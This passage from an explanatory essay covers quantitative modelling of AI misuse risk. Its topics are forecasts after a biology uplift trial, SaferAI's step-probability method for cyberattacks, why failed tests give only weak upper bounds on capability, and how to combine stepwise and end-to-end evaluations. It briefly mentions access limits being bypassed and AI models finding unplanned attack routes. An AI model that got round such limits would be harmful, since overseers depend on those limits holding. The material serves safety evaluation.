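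The change in estimated outbreak risk was fairly small for such a surprising result, but this makes sense because the trial measured what novices could do, and an outbreak could also start with an expert or a laboratory accident. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters lowered their estimates of the factor the trial had measured, novices' ability to produce a virus from start to finish, by much more than they lowered their estimates of outbreak risk.

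Their answers about hypothetical future trials fit this explanation too. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. A fixed risk of 0.2% plus another 0.1% for every five percentage points of novice success would give similar figures of 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. On this reading, the forecasters thought that about two-thirds of the current risk had nothing to do with how well novices performed. But these are medians, so it is possible that no individual forecaster thought this.

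The median forecaster expected the AI group's success rate to reach 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that led novices to unworkable plans.

### Turning test scores into step probabilities

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed a more systematic way to make such estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the expected annual damage from one kind of attack as

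$$R = N \times f \times P \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $f$ is how many attempts each makes per year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ is the damage from a successful attack. Separating these factors is useful because AI could affect all of them. If it increased each by half, none of the changes would look dramatic, but the expected damage would be about five times as high ($1.5^4$).

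The method begins with estimates for a world without useful AI, based on incident records, case studies and expert advice. The researchers rank the tasks in an AI benchmark by difficulty and choose about five of them. For each task, they ask experts what value each factor would have if this were the hardest task an attacker's AI model could solve. Experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They discuss their answers and estimate again. Finally, a computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and calculates the total risk for each draw.

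Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. They divided each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and calculated the chance of success as

$$P = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B),$$

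where $s_i$ is success at step $i$ and $B$ is the benchmark score. Each expert therefore estimated the chance of a step given that the previous one had succeeded, which avoids the simplest form of the independence error. The shortcut of looking back only one step is safe if nobody can reach a step without passing all the earlier ones. The method still treats the number of attackers as separate from their chance of success, although Murray and colleagues accept that better odds would probably attract more attackers.

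Murray and colleagues sometimes set the chance of evading defences to 100% to avoid counting obstacles twice, because the experts' figures for other steps already included the risk of getting caught.

The weakest part of the estimate is the connection between the benchmark score and the chance of success at a step. Murray and colleagues say that no objectively verifiable data connects the two, so the numbers have to come from expert judgement. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts each had to give up to 50 sets of figures. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert gave the same answer for every benchmark task linked to a factor, as if the AI model's ability made no difference. Neither of the two benchmarks tested the ability to deceive people, but the researchers had to use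 them even for steps that depended on deception.

The starting figures are easier to check than this link. In one test, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons for them, before a cybersecurity expert reviewed it. The expert objected to all three. Reviewers can recognise a wrong figure for ordinary ransomware attacks because there have been many of them, but they have no such experience with attackers whose AI can solve benchmark tasks that no current model can.

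For the other eight scenarios, the team used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounds these differences, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

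The simulated estimates also implied that the AI models of 2025 would *reduce* the damage from espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the starting estimates, so they left out some of the rare, very expensive attacks, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

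Jackson and colleagues think the underlying problem is that evaluators and risk modellers need different things. Evaluators want controlled tests that they can repeat and compare, while risk modellers need to know what happens when real attackers face defenders who adapt. Expert judgement is partly filling in for measurements that nobody has made. The survey on the Active Site trial is a reason to be careful about relying on experts, because the virologists knew the most about the laboratory work and made the least accurate predictions.

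Errors in the test scores could affect the estimate for every step. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a true success probability of 0.6, but experts estimate 0.5 for each because evaluators failed to elicit the model's full capability. The estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds would be 3.1% instead of 7.8%. According to Murray and colleagues, the probability of such under-elicitation would outweigh every other factor in their risk models if they included it.

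Even so, the models are useful for comparing safeguards. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models could give very different estimates of annual damage but the same answer about which of three safeguards would prevent the most. Setting a limit on acceptable risk requires much more accurate numbers, and a model that covers only some of the possible attacks will tend to underestimate the total.

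### What a failed step rules out

An evaluator can show that an attack is impossible, instead of estimating how likely it is, by showing that a necessary step would fail. This may be harder than it seems, because a step is necessary only if the attacker has no substitute for it.

SaferAI's method makes this explicit by distinguishing three ways for the parts of an attack to combine. The attacker may need all of them, may need only one and be able to try each in turn, or may have to commit to one. Suppose someone who needs access to a network has a 10% chance of breaking in with an AI model's help and a 40% chance of buying a stolen password. If the attempts are independent and the attacker can try both, the chance of getting in is

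$$1 - (1 - 0.1)(1 - 0.4) = 0.46.$$

An attacker who has to choose between buying the password and using the model to break into the network would buy the password and get in 40% of the time. If a test showed that the model can never break in, the estimate for an attacker who can try both would fall to 40%, while the estimate for one who has to choose would not change. To rule out the attack, someone would also have to stop the sale of passwords.

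Passing a necessary step doesn't show that the attack is possible either. In the opening example, the attacker nearly always has a workable plan but rarely succeeds. A good planning score only removes one reason to think the attack would fail.

Failing a test is also weaker evidence than failing the step itself. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one, because a model that fails might succeed with better prompts, more training or new scaffolding. A model can also fail by chance. If it fails 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who could make another 100 attempts without getting caught would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

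Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out some misuse if they were better than the attackers at getting dangerous results from the model. Evaluators may have versions of the model without safeguards and be able to train them further for the task. They lose this advantage if the attackers can download or steal the model.

Limits on access, such as a missing network connection, are easier to verify and are a stronger basis for ruling out a risk than a low test score, but only while they stay in place and nobody bypasses them on the system's behalf.

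Risk models can also rule out an attack by accident. If no amateur hackers currently attack uranium-processing plants, the number of attackers, $N$, is zero, and multiplying it by any increase due to AI still gives zero. Murray and colleagues recognise that modelling a new kind of attack therefore requires estimating the absolute number of attackers, not just how much that number would grow.

### Testing the steps and the whole

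*End-to-end* tests, which run an attack or a harmless substitute from beginning to end, avoid many of these problems because their results already reflect how the steps depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues argue that testing capabilities in isolation misses the interactions between them and can make a risk look larger or smaller than it is.

Some of these interactions involve partial success. An intruder may get into a network but leave traces that make later discovery more likely. A separate test of breaking in would record a success, and SaferAI's models, in which each step either succeeds or fails, would not include the damage to the intruder's later chances. End-to-end tests can also reveal routes that nobody thought to test. Evaluators could not have tested the steps of the successful attacks on Zero Energy separately, because nobody had planned the route before the AI models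 found it.

The main disadvantage of end-to-end tests is that they do not show why an attempt failed. In the Active Site trial, finding out why so many novices had failed at cloning required a separate reanalysis. The results also apply only to attackers who start with the same information and access, and they do not show developers which safeguard would help most.

Evaluators can combine the benefits of separate tests and complete runs by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps and comparing the product with the success rate of complete runs. Suppose a model on a cyber range passes separate tests of three steps 80%, 50% and 50% of the time. The product is 20%, but the model succeeds in only 6% of complete runs. The evaluators then start some runs at the second step, with a correct result from the first already in place, and 25% of these succeed. This matches the prediction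 from the separate tests of the last two steps, so the problem lies in the first. That step must produce a usable result in only 24% of complete runs ($0.06 / 0.25$). Its separate test was too lenient because it counted results as passes even when the model could not use them in the next step.

If the model had instead succeeded in 40% of complete runs, the evaluators would check whether it had found a way around one of the steps or had gained information in one step that made a later one easier. They could usually tell which from the records of the runs.

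The same approach could test the link between benchmark scores and risk. SaferAI's researchers hope to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. If they also predicted the success rate for each step, a wrong total would be easier to trace to the estimate that caused it. In biology, nobody can safely run the whole attack, so researchers could make such predictions only for harmless substitutes. They would still have to estimate how well the results applied to a real attack.
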